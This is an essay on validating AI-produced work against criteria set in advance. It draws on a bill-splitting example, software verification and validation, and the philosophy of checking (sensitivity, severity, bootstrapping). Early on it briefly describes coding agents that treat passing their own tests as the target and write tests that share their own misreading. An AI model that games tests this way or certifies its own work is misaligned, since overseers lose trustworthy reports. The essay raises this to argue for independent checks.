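# Validating AI-produced work: checking it against criteria before accepting it

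## Generating, reviewing and validating

Validation means checking finished work against criteria set before seeing it, using a method that would have revealed if the work was wrong. It ends with accepting or rejecting the work. Software engineers have argued about how to do it for decades, and AI agents (language models that run in a loop and can edit files and execute programs) have now made it a problem for many more people. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how a coding agent interprets a request, writes the program, writes and runs tests for it, fixes what fails and declares the result ready. Other agents produce reports and mathematical proofs that look just as finished. The person who then has to decide whether to rely on the work usually did not make it and often cannot read all of it.

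The *producer* is the agent or person who made the work. The *checker* is the program, model or person that tests the work against the criteria.

### Splitting a bill

Some friends want a small function that splits a restaurant bill evenly. It takes the total in whole cents and the number of people, k, and returns k shares. They ask an agent for it and get this:

```python
def split(total, k):
    share = total // k
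    return [share] * k
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder, and the last line repeats the share k times. For a bill of 1,000 cents and four people, the function returns 250 each, which is right. For three people it returns 333 each, which comes to 999, one cent short. The function works only when k divides the total evenly. With a 1,000-cent bill, it works for parties of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, so someone who tries a few round numbers will probably see nothing wrong.

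The agent was *generating*, which ends when the output looks finished to its producer. Others can conclude only that the producer found nothing more to do, even when the agent reports that all its tests pass. Sion and April give several reasons for this. The agent's loop ends when the tests pass, so passing them becomes the target, and far more programs can pass a finite list of tests than can do what the request asked for. The program and the tests may also come from the same misreading. An agent that took "evenly" to mean equal shares, ignoring any remainder, will write a test that expects 333, 333, 333 when 1,000 cents are split among three people, and its incorrect program will pass. Even a producer who understood the request perfectly tests only the cases that came to mind.

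*Reviewing* is reading the work and commenting on it. A reviewer of these three lines might point out that the function crashes when k is zero and that it lacks a description for later programmers. Both comments are correct and useful, but the reviewer has not noticed the missing cent. What a review covers depends on what the reader happens to notice, and the comments don't record what the reader passed over. A review without objections therefore shows only that this reader saw nothing to object to. How much that is worth depends on the reader, and how much human readers catch is an empirical question.

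In *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, the programmer choutos (2026) replaces the question of whether one has read the code with "do I have sufficient evidence that this code is correct?" Careful reading can supply some of that evidence, as can other methods. Review and validation are therefore compatible, and a reader who works through a fixed list of conditions and must then accept or reject the code is validating it by reading.

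*Validating* the bill-splitter starts before the program exists, with a list of what must be true of any acceptable result:

- there are k shares;
- each share is a whole number of cents;
- the shares add up to the total;
- no two shares differ by more than one cent.

Then someone runs the function on 1,000 cents and three people and adds up the result, which takes less time than the review did. The sum is 999, so the third condition fails and the verdict is to reject.

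Setting the criteria before seeing the output matters, because somebody who sees 333, 333, 333 first can easily decide that the missing cent was never important. Sion and April want a person to approve the list of claims before any program exists, so that the builder cannot shape the claims afterwards. The choice of test matters just as much. Running the faulty function with four people would have been no use, because it gives the right answer in that case, and a check that could not have failed is no evidence. SE-ML's engineering guide *Verification-First Engineering* has a working rule that covers both points, which is to define success first and then run the easiest check that could show the output is wrong.

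A correct version hands the leftover cents out one at a time:

```python
def split(total, k):
    share, extra = divmod(total, k)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (k - extra)
```

Here `divmod` returns the share and the remainder, and each leftover cent goes to a different person. For 1,000 cents and three people, the result is 334, 333, 333.

Accepting work justifies believing that it meets those criteria only as far as the method checked them. One test run checks little, and even a professional test suite leaves a good deal unchecked. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications, precise enough for a computer to prove things about, for 500 real software issues whose repairs developers normally judge by running tests. Of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the tests, a quarter had counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the repaired code violated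 the specification. Some of these could in principle come from specifications that are too strict, although the group included an issue only after both mechanical and adversarial checks of its specification had agreed.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

The four conditions above are a small *specification*, a written statement of what the work must do or contain. Engineers ask two separate questions about it. In *verification*, they ask "am I building the product right?", and in *validation*, in this narrower sense, they ask "am I building the right product?" Software engineer Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) is the classic treatment, and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his wording.

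Suppose one of the friends had only a salad. The corrected function meets all four conditions for every bill, so it passes verification. But the friends needed shares in proportion to what each person ordered. An even split was the wrong thing to specify, and testing against the four conditions can't reveal that. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, explain why this keeps happening: a specification describes one proposed solution to a problem, and people write it, so it contains mistakes. They also distinguish verification, which compares two descriptions with each other, from validation in the narrow sense, which compares a description with what people actually need. A precise enough specification leaves no room for dispute in verification, while validation takes human judgment and leaves room for disagreement.

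Sion and April put the relation into symbols, following earlier work by Zave and Jackson. Let $R$ be the need, $S$ the specification, $P$ the program and $W$ the assumptions about the world in which the program will run. Development has succeeded when

$$P \models S \quad\text{and}\quad S \wedge W \models R,$$

where $\models$ means "guarantees". The program must guarantee the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions must guarantee that the need is met. The $W$ is easy to forget. If the friends assumed that the total already included the tip, and it did not, then a correct program built to a sensible specification still leaves the waiter without one.

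Writers have never used "verification" and "validation" uniformly. The software standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2004) combines both questions in a single process, "verification and validation". The Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for rating software organisations, defines validation as checking whether software satisfies its *specified* requirements, according to lecture notes that share the textbook chapter's title, *A Framework for Test and Analysis*. Boehm would have called that verification. According to SEBoK's *System Verification*, the systems engineers' handbook states that people often understand the two terms as one concept.

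From here on, "validation" covers both questions, because someone who receives work from an agent has to ask both. A bad answer to either is a reason to send the work back.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

A checker needs a standard for judging whether a result is right, which testers call an *oracle*. It can be an answer key, an older program known to work, a person who knows the subject, or a rule such as "the shares must add up to the total". Sion and April define a test as an input paired with an oracle.

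Oracles can be wrong too. Suppose the checker's answer key for splitting 1,000 cents among three people is 334, 333, 333. A program that gives the extra cent to the last person returns 333, 333, 334. This meets all four conditions, but the checker rejects it because it doesn't match the key. Rejecting correct work like this is called a *false rejection*. The opposite error, accepting incorrect work, is a *false acceptance*, as when someone tries the first program on a party of four and approves it.

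Pezzè and Young call a method that can accept faulty programs "optimistic" and one that can reject good programs "pessimistic". Testing is their standard case of optimism, since for most programs no finite number of tests can guarantee correctness. Their example of deliberate pessimism is a rule in the programming language Java, which forbids any program with a path on which a variable has no value before its first use, even if the program could never take that path. The rule excludes some good programs, but it also eliminates a whole class of faults. Pessimistic methods become hard to use when they produce too many false alarms, because a person can pick out a few real faults from a few false alarms but cannot cope with a long list that is mostly false alarms.

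A checker's two error rates can differ widely. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a benchmark by Mahmud, RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs, confirmed by simulation. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Given a hundred designs of which ninety are correct, the model at 59% would reject about 53 correct designs along with the ten or so faulty ones. These false rejections would make it close to useless, but reporting only the share of faults it catches would leave them out.

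### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who delegate work to AI assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei finds this asymmetry nearly everywhere and gives sudoku as an example. To check a completed grid, one confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are still in place. This takes a few minutes and no ingenuity, while filling in the grid can take an evening.

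Theoretical computer science has a version of the same idea. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions they can verify efficiently. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that it is an open question whether some problems in NP are really harder to solve than to verify. Most researchers believe they are. This supports the general claim less than it seems to, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

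Wei also gives examples where checking work takes as long as producing it, or longer. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test.

Showing that a long program has no faults is one of these harder cases. One bad input is enough to show that a program is faulty, and anyone can confirm the missing cent in seconds, but ruling out faults requires covering every input. Pezzè and Young give the example of a function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. (The chapter says 30,000 years because it rounds $2^{64}$ to $10^{21}$.) The bill-splitter also takes two integers,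 so it has the same problem.

For something this small, algebra can replace the 585 years. Write the total as $kq + r$, with $r$ smaller than $k$. The corrected function charges $r$ people $q+1$ cents and the other $k-r$ people $q$ cents, and

$$r(q+1) + (k-r)q = kq + r,$$

which is the total. But no procedure will do this for every program. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops, and Pezzè and Young note that an infallible check for almost any interesting property of a program's behaviour would solve Turing's problem as well. The theorem does not rule out success with any particular program. It rules out a method that always succeeds.

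Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, give some idea of how hard it is in practice to prove things about programs. Their coding agent attempted 2,356 programming exercises. For 2,045 of them, it wrote a program that passed all the reference tests and was successfully translated into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Another agent then wrote statements about what the programs do. The group's prover had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054. The same prover solves 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a difficult university mathematics competition. The success rates for writing programs and proving statements aren't directly comparable, because the agent deliberately made some statements false, and those can't be proved. Still, writing a program that passes its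 tests looks a good deal easier here than proving things about it.

People who cannot check a program don't have to accept it. They can ask for a simpler one, or for one that comes with a proof. Once a Lean proof exists, a computer can check it with little computation. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who already has a thorough set of test cases can check any solution quickly. These approaches shift the difficulty to the producer who must find the proof or to whoever wrote the tests, and they depend on the specification being the right one.

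*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both writing and checking proofs in university-level mathematics. Models wrote proofs for 245 problems and judged 888 proofs by other models that mathematicians with doctoral-level training had already marked valid or invalid. The best prover, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 64.5 out of 100 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones. As a checker, it accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, with 59.0, and a much more lenient checker. It accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

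These results show that being good at proving does not make a model a good checker. They don't show which task is easier, because the group had removed the proofs that were trivial to judge, making the checking task harder than everyday checking, and the proving task was scored by an automatic checker that makes errors too. Counting correct verdicts also overstates how well a model checks proofs. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model also gave a sound reason and found the error.

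An earlier study, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reached a more hopeful conclusion. Experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 proofs by three models, and each model then graded its own steps. On nearly every problem, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the researchers took this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier. But this is a low bar, because a checker that marks every step "correct" without reading it agrees with the experts on exactly the steps the model got right, so its grading score equals its writing score. The weaker checkers in the study came close to doing this, marking nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, averaging 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps.

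The asymmetry seems to hold for plain facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. After being retrained with a different answer, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old, so a checker in that state is no help in finding out-of-date statements.

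In all of these experiments, the checker judges a finished item. Validation also requires someone to build the check, which appears to be a separate skill. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small and mid-sized open models to judge programs and write test suites for short programming tasks, in one attempt and without extended reasoning. The models judged programs well, scoring 0.74 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the test suites they wrote for the same tasks accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, mostly because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

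## When a check can tell right from wrong

Running the faulty bill-splitter on a party of four gave a correct answer and no evidence that the function works. Epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and evidence, has a good deal to say about why, although philosophers wrote far more about knowing than about checking until Guido Melchior of the University of Graz gave checking a theory of its own. Melchior (2019), in *Knowing and Checking*, sets the theory out at book length, and his short summary, *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022), reduces it to three conditions. Let p be any claim, such as "the brakes work". Someone has checked that p was true by using a method M if and only if:

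1. the person intentionally used M to determine whether p is true;
2. M responds to the truth or falsity of p in the right way, and above all is *sensitive* to it;
3. M accurately indicated that p.

A method is sensitive to a claim if, were the claim false, the method would not indicate that it is true. In Melchior's example of a method that is not sensitive, Mary tosses a coin to find out whether her brakes work. Suppose the brakes work and the coin lands on the side she chose for "working". She meant to find out and got the right answer, but she has not checked her brakes, because the coin could have landed the same way if they didn't work. If she presses the pedal while rolling slowly across an empty car park, she has checked them, because the car would have kept rolling if the brakes didn't work.

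"If the claim were false" needs interpretation, because almost anything could be different in a case where the brakes fail. Philosophers usually imagine situations where the claim is false but which are otherwise most like the actual one (the "nearest possible worlds"), and ask what the method would indicate there. For Mary, that means a situation where a brake line is leaking, not one where the brakes are dead and a demon stops the car whenever she presses the pedal.

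Sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A checker that rejects everything is sensitive to every claim, because it never accepts a false one. But it fails the third condition, because it can never indicate that a true claim is true.

### Methods that cannot check anything

Melchior excludes three kinds of method. A *random* method, like Mary's coin, gives answers unrelated to the facts. An *opposing* method is always wrong, like a battery light wired backwards so that it glows green when the battery is flat. (He assumes the user doesn't know this, since someone who knew could read the light in reverse.) A *monotonous* method gives the same answer whatever the facts are, like a thermometer stuck at 37°C, which never shows a fever.

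Methods that always give the same answer are the hardest to notice, because they can have an excellent record. A thermometer stuck at a normal temperature is right about every healthy person, so a school nurse who sees mostly healthy children could trust it for months. The nurse can't tell from its record whether it would detect a fever, because the record depends only on how many of the children were healthy.

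Melchior calls all three kinds strongly insensitive, meaning that they would indicate that the claim is true even if it were false. This describes the thermometer and the battery light exactly, but it fits the coin less well, since a coin would flag bad brakes about half the time. The coin fails because half the time is not often enough, which is hard to express in a yes-or-no condition.

A perfect method would indicate p whenever p was true and not-p whenever p was false, but a method that is more reliable in one direction than the other can also be good enough. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires is still a decent way to check that there is no fire. It sometimes falsely rejects the claim that there is no fire, but its silence is still evidence that the claim is true.

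### Knowing without checking

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows that p when p is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. The third condition, called sensitivity, seems to rule out some ordinary predictions that count as knowledge. Siscoe, in *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry*, retells the best-known case, from Ernest Sosa. A man in a high-rise drops a bag of rubbish down the chute. He surely knows that it will soon be in the basement. Yet if the bag had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens, he would still have believed that it was about to arrive, so his belief is insensitive.

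He clearly has not *checked* that the bag reached the basement. To do that, he would have to go down and look, or use some other method that would give a different result if the bag had snagged. Melchior concludes that philosophers had attached the sensitivity condition to the wrong concept, because checking requires it and knowing plausibly does not. If that is right, a producer's good record can be an excellent reason to believe that the latest piece of work is correct, and even a way of knowing it, without being a check of that piece, since the record would look the same if that piece were wrong.

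A method is also sensitive only relative to a particular claim. A visitor who looks into a pen at the zoo can check that it holds a zebra, since without a zebra the pen would probably be empty or hold an animal that doesn't look like one. The visitor can't check by looking that the animal is not a mule painted with stripes, because a well-painted mule would look the same. This is odd, since a zebra cannot be a painted mule, but Melchior accepts it. On his view, checking a claim does not amount to checking everything that follows from it.

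### Checking a source against itself

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which Titelbaum describes in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows what goes wrong when the method of testing is also the thing being tested. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches her conclusion, she counts the gauge as right on that occasion. After many days of this, she has a long list of such occasions and infers that the gauge is reliable.

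Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Each step looks harmless, but the procedure as a whole is worthless because it would have produced the same flawless record for a broken gauge. That makes it monotonous, in Melchior's terms.

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne has set up a "no-lose investigation". She starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that nothing in her procedure could justify the opposite conclusion. If the procedure is legitimate, she also knows that it will justify her belief if the gauge is reliable. He thinks no correct theory of justification can permit this, at least where nobody forgets anything relevant, because an investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. In another of his stories, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to tell true tales of his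 conquests, or convincing made-up ones if he has none. The king can't learn from these stories whether the jester is a ladies' man, even if every one of them is true.

Roxanne needs a second source, such as a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum complains that people who recommend an "independent" check rarely explain what independence means. Melchior answers that the other source must be *modally* independent, meaning that it must not go wrong in the same circumstances and in the same way. A second dial on the dashboard would not help if it read from the same float in the tank. The agent that read "evenly" as "ignore the remainder" and then wrote a test expecting 333, 333, 333 had the same problem, because its test relied on the same misreading.

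### Objections to the sensitivity account

In *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, Melchior (2023) answers Peter Baumann, who doubted that ordinary speakers use "check" as strictly as Melchior does. Baumann notes that we say someone checked when they used a respectable but insensitive method and got the right answer. Melchior grants this for reports made afterwards, when the correct result is already known, but says it sounds wrong beforehand. Nobody would say that Mary is about to check her brakes successfully by a method that always gives the same result.

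Kelly Becker questioned whether checking for something requires intending to check for it. Suppose someone looks behind a tree to see whether Tom or Jerry is hiding there, and finds Tom. Asked later whether Daffy was there, he can apparently answer "No, I checked", although he never intended to check for Daffy. Melchior replies that this is loose talk. A scientist who investigates one phenomenon and stumbles on another has discovered the second without having investigated it. The disagreement seems mostly about wording in Becker's case, but it is more substantive when a reader finds three mistakes in a document by chance and later vouches for the whole document.

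Becker also pointed out that the verdict depends on how one describes the method. If a person's method is "seeing that there is a zebra", it can't mislead, because nobody can see that there is a zebra when there isn't one. Descriptions of this kind could make even bootstrapping look sensitive. Becker does not endorse describing methods this way, and Melchior rules it out by defining the method by what the checker intends to do. Roxanne intends to read the gauge, and she would be doing the same thing if it were broken.

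Danilo Šuster (2023), in *A Note on Knowing and Checking*, objects that a checker should have to consider only the seriously possible ways in which a claim could be false. In the paper's example, a doctor has to say whether a patient has "exotitis", an invented disease so rare that the patient would have it only in remote possible worlds. The doctor consults the statistics and answers no. This method is *safe*, in the philosophers' sense that it could not easily have given a false answer, but it isn't *sensitive*, because the statistics would be the same if the patient were ill. Šuster thinks such careful probabilistic reasoning can still count as a modest form of checking.

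Melchior answers that the seriousness of a possibility either depends on the context or doesn't. If it doesn't, exotitis is never a serious possibility, and tossing a coin would be as good a check for it as any. If it does, asking whether this patient has exotitis is enough to make the possibility serious, and the method has to be able to detect it. He thinks the doctor checked how likely the disease is, but the patient's family wanted to know whether the patient has it. This seems right about what the doctor may claim to have done, though it leaves open whether a blood test would be worth the money.

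The hardest cases for the account are truths that could not have been otherwise, such as 12 + 14 = 26. On the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, any conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is automatically true, because no possible world can make it false. "If 12 + 14 were not 26, the coin would not have indicated that it was" is therefore true, and tossing a coin counts as a sensitive way to check arithmetic. Nozick dropped the sensitivity condition for logical necessities. Duncan Pritchard, who prefers safety to sensitivity, also judges a method by how it does on similar claims, where a coin would soon give a wrong answer.

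Melchior's counterexample to Pritchard is René, who in 1950 belongs to a cult that believes every theorem Pierre de Fermat proved, plus his last theorem, which no one had yet proved. The cult relies on an old document that lists the theorems without proofs. Everything on the list is necessarily true, so René's method never goes wrong, even on neighbouring claims, but it would be strange to say that he knows the last theorem. Melchior would rather consider *impossible* worlds as well. In the nearest impossible world where the last theorem is false, the document presumably still lists it, so reading the document is not a check. Šuster objected that a mathematician as good as Fermat would not have written the theorem down if it had been false. Melchior thinks Fermat probably lacked the tools to prove it and so could easily have believed it anyway. He admits that impossible worlds are controversial,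 but adds that even his opponents feel that some conditionals about what would follow from an impossibility are false, and they have to explain that feeling away.

The same problem affects programs. Algebra guarantees that the corrected bill-splitter's shares add up to the total, so "if its shares did not add up" describes an impossible case. A simpler way out here is to change the claim slightly, to say that *the program the agent delivered* meets the condition. That claim could well have been false, because the agent could have delivered a different program. We can then ask what the check would have done with that other program, and programmers find out by planting faults on purpose and running the check.

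### Severity

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo arrived at a similar requirement from statistics, building on Karl Popper's idea that a theory deserves credit when attempts to refute it fail. Her minimal principle is that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have revealed its flaws (Mayo, 2024). The full requirement in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) is that the data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the *severity* of the test.

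Severity comes in degrees, which accounts for Mary's coin. Suppose someone tests the faulty bill-splitter on 1,000 cents and a party size drawn at random from one to ten. The function gives wrong answers for 3, 6, 7 and 9 people, so the run has a 0.4 probability of exposing the missing remainder. If a function passes one such run, the claim that it lacks this fault has passed with a severity of only 0.4.

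The two requirements also differ in which failures they cover. Sensitivity concerns only the nearest cases in which the claim is false, while Mayo wants grounds for ruling out all the relevant ways it could be false. The random run had a nine in ten chance of missing a different fault that showed up only for parties of seven, so "the function is correct" has passed a much weaker test than "the function doesn't lose the remainder".

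Mayo illustrates the point with an example from the critics she is answering. Someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses, that 90% of swans are white and that all swans are black. A white swan is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the observation favours the first infinitely strongly. But it does almost nothing to rule out other figures, such as 30% or 50%, so the 90% hypothesis remains poorly tested.

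Severity also depends on how the tester arrived at the result. If a company tests twenty useless remedies, each with an independent 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one will look effective is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that result, the data may look impressive, but the procedure would probably produce such a result even when no remedy works.

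Many statisticians reject this last step. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under the competing hypotheses, so how the experimenter chose what to test or when to stop makes no difference. The *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the two probabilities, ignores such choices, as Mayo's main opponents in the paper, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, agree. They propose a Bayesian version of severity that rewards hypotheses for making specific predictions, but Mayo argues that this cannot deal with data-dredging. The disagreement is about how to weigh a result after the fact, and it gives nobody a reason to choose a check that was bound to pass.

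### Checking what one already knows

Several philosophers think there is something irrational about rechecking work that one already knows is correct. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley see some merit in the view that a person who knows the coffee pot is off should not go back to look. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, explains the irrationality by arguing that to inquire into a question is to have it open, which means suspending judgment about it. That is why it makes no sense to say, "I know who won the 2016 election, but I'm curious: who won it?" A person who rechecks a stove therefore moves in a circle, from a settled belief that it is off, to suspended judgment, to another look at the dial, and back to the belief.

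Woodard (2022) argues in *Why Double-Check?* that a person can rationally double-check something while knowing it. In one of her examples, Riley solves an algebra problem in an exam, gets x = 15 and knows that this is right, but puts 15 back into the original equation to make sure. This doesn't seem irrational, and a student who skips the check is hardly better off. On the opposing view, however, Riley stops knowing the answer while checking it, whereas a classmate who ran out of time to check still knows it.

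Woodard denies Friedman's claim that inquiry requires suspending judgment. She argues that it requires some openness to being wrong, which people can have about things they believe. She also points out that people can naturally say, "I know I bought the tickets, and I'm double-checking to be sure." Double-checking can bring certainty, more confidence, better justification, knowledge *that* one knows, a belief that will survive new evidence, or protection against a further source of error, and none of these requires ignorance at the start.

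Others have tried to soften the dispute. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees that double-checking can be rational but holds that it still aims at knowledge, since a person can sensibly pursue an aim they have already achieved. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, holds that the double-checker deliberately sets aside something they already know. Palmira (2024), in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, goes further than Woodard and argues that people have a duty to double-check when they get evidence that their own reasoning may have gone wrong. In one case, Andrea ought to check again whether a bill comes to $45.

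Friedman and Woodard agree more about what makes a re-check worthwhile than about what to call the re-checker's state of mind. Friedman notes that looking at the same stove dial repeatedly soon becomes idle, while feeling the burner or asking a neighbour adds something. Woodard makes the same point with a scientific example from Ian Hacking. Researchers have seen dense bodies in blood platelets through light microscopes, and others have replicated the result. Carla's team knows that the bodies exist but looks for them again with a transmission electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process. If the bodies were an artefact of the way light passes through the sample, another light microscope could well show them too, but an electron microscope probably wouldn't. The second method therefore makes the researchers' belief sensitive to an error that repeating the first might never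 expose.

### Choosing a check that could fail

Despite their disagreements, these accounts all give a checker much the same job before the check begins, which is to work out how the claim could be false and make sure the check would then give a different result. Suppose a new version of the bill-splitter gives all the leftover cents to the first person. Splitting 1,000 cents among three people exposed the original fault, but it misses this one because only one cent is left over, and the result of 334, 333, 333 is correct. With 1,001 cents the function returns 335, 333, 333. Adding up the shares doesn't reveal the mistake, because they still total 1,001. To catch it, the checker has to test that no two shares differ by more than one cent, and use a bill that leaves at least two cents over.

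Melchior accepts that a person can check something successfully without knowing whether the method is sensitive, as a driver can use a good gauge without having tested it. He calls it *reflective* checking when the person does know.

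## Writing the acceptance criteria before the work is seen

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that the work must meet before anyone accepts it, worded so that a check could find it false. One way to get from a vague wish to a list of such conditions is to:

1. write down the need, in the words of the people who have it;
2. write the specification, along with whatever it assumes about the rest of the world;
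3. break the specification into claims that could turn out to be false;
4. name the evidence that would settle each claim, and the threshold for passing;
5. list the questions that the specification leaves open.

The friends splitting the restaurant bill need to pay it in full, and they want everyone to pay the same. Three people cannot split 1,000 cents equally, so the specification replaces "the same" with the four conditions listed earlier.

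A good way to test a list like this is to delete one condition and look for a bad program that meets all the others. Without the rule that there are k shares, a function could return a single share of 1,000 cents and leave one person with the whole bill. If the shares didn't have to be whole cents, it could charge everyone 333⅓ cents, which nobody can pay. If they didn't have to add up to the total, the original function would pass despite losing a cent. And if they could differ by more than a cent, the first person could pay 1,000 cents and the others nothing.

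Together, the four conditions determine the amounts. Let $m$ be the smallest share. Every other share is $m$ or $m+1$, so if $j$ people pay $m+1$, the total is $km + j$. At least one person pays $m$, so $j$ is less than $k$, and $m$ and $j$ are therefore the quotient and remainder when the total is divided by $k$. For 1,000 cents and three people, the shares must be 333, 333 and 334 in some order.

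The order of the shares depends on who pays the extra cents, which is still undecided. If the friends don't care, the check must accept every order. Splitting 1,005 cents among ten people allows 252 orders, so a checker with a single answer key would reject 251 correct results. If the friends decide that whoever chose the restaurant pays extra, that becomes a fifth condition, and the function needs that person as an input. Either choice is fine, but someone should make it before the agent makes it by accident.

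The finished list might look like this:

```
Need          The restaurant gets its money, and everyone pays
              the same, as nearly as whole cents allow.
Assumptions   The total includes tax and tip.
              Everyone has agreed to an even split.
Claims        C1  There are k shares.
              C2  Each share is a whole number of cents.
              C3  The shares add up to the total.
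              C4  No two shares differ by more than one cent.
Evidence      Run every total from 0 to 2,000 cents with every k
              from 1 to 12. Threshold: no failures in 24,012 runs.
Open          Who pays the odd cent?
              What should happen when k is 0?
```

The evidence line also shows what an acceptance would leave out. Nobody will have tested a wedding party of 80.

Claims about prose are harder to word than claims about amounts of money, and a number often helps. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked people and language models to write criteria for AI answers to questions about nutrition and algebra. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% each of fibre and protein. A model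 wrote a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar. Two people using the dietitian's criterion and a cereal box would reach the same verdict, but they could disagree about whether an assessment was detailed.

### Why criteria written afterwards fit the work

In the same study, ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay people who had used such services and five models wrote criteria after reading only the question, then revised them after reading three AI answers. When revising, all three groups based criteria on features of the answers. The experts and lay people also added criteria in response to errors and gaps, but the models did not. Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model writing criteria from finished answers may reinforce the errors in them. The study was small and qualitative, and its models were from the GPT-4o generation and had minimal instructions,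 so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect today.

The mechanism is plausible, though. Someone reading a finished answer is likely to check the things it contains, and nothing on the page draws attention to what is missing, such as the odd cent.

A serious objection to fixing criteria first is that people often don't know what they want until they see something they don't want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people needed criteria to grade model outputs, but had to start grading to work out what their criteria were. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted old criteria as they went along. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool built on the same observation and criticises earlier tools for making users state their criteria at the outset.

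I think both sides are partly right, and the conflict mostly disappears if people work out their criteria on trial work that nobody intends to accept.

The friends could ask the agent for a throwaway version, try it on some old receipts, revise the list of conditions and only then ask for the real function. If the real function reveals a missing condition, they should add it if the need alone justifies it. They should be more suspicious of dropping a condition that the work has just failed, although this is sometimes right, as when an answer key accepts only one order of the shares.

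### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Moving from the need to the specification is harder than it looks. Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood the basic issues better. Their framework separates what people want from what is already true. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a *requirement* as a condition in the world that the customer wants the new system to bring about, and an *environment assertion* as a condition that holds whatever the system does. A *specification* also describes what the customer wants, but it covers only the events and states that the computer shares with the world, such as the signal that starts a motor.

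Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want it to stop level with their floor, but a computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car coast for 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches too high even though the program meets its specification, so testing the program against that specification would not reveal the problem.

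University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from Zave and Jackson's work, defines a specification as something that developers can implement directly. Some requirements have no such specification. For example, a customer might want a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't tell who pressed which button, so no program can do this without new equipment. Anyone who made this rule an acceptance criterion for the software would have to reject every program.

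Lecture slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, apply the framework to the accident of Lufthansa flight 2904, which landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993 and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. In the slides' simplified account, the requirement was that reverse thrust should be available exactly when the aircraft was moving on the runway. The specification made it available exactly when sensors detected pulses from the wheels. Meeting the specification would satisfy the requirement under two assumptions: that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and that the sensors detect pulses exactly when the wheels turn. But an aircraft can slide along a wet runway on a film of water while its wheels barely turn, and software that meets the specification then withholds reverse thrust when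 the pilots need it.

The assumptions have their own line in the friends' list because someone has to look at the receipt to find out whether the total includes the tip.

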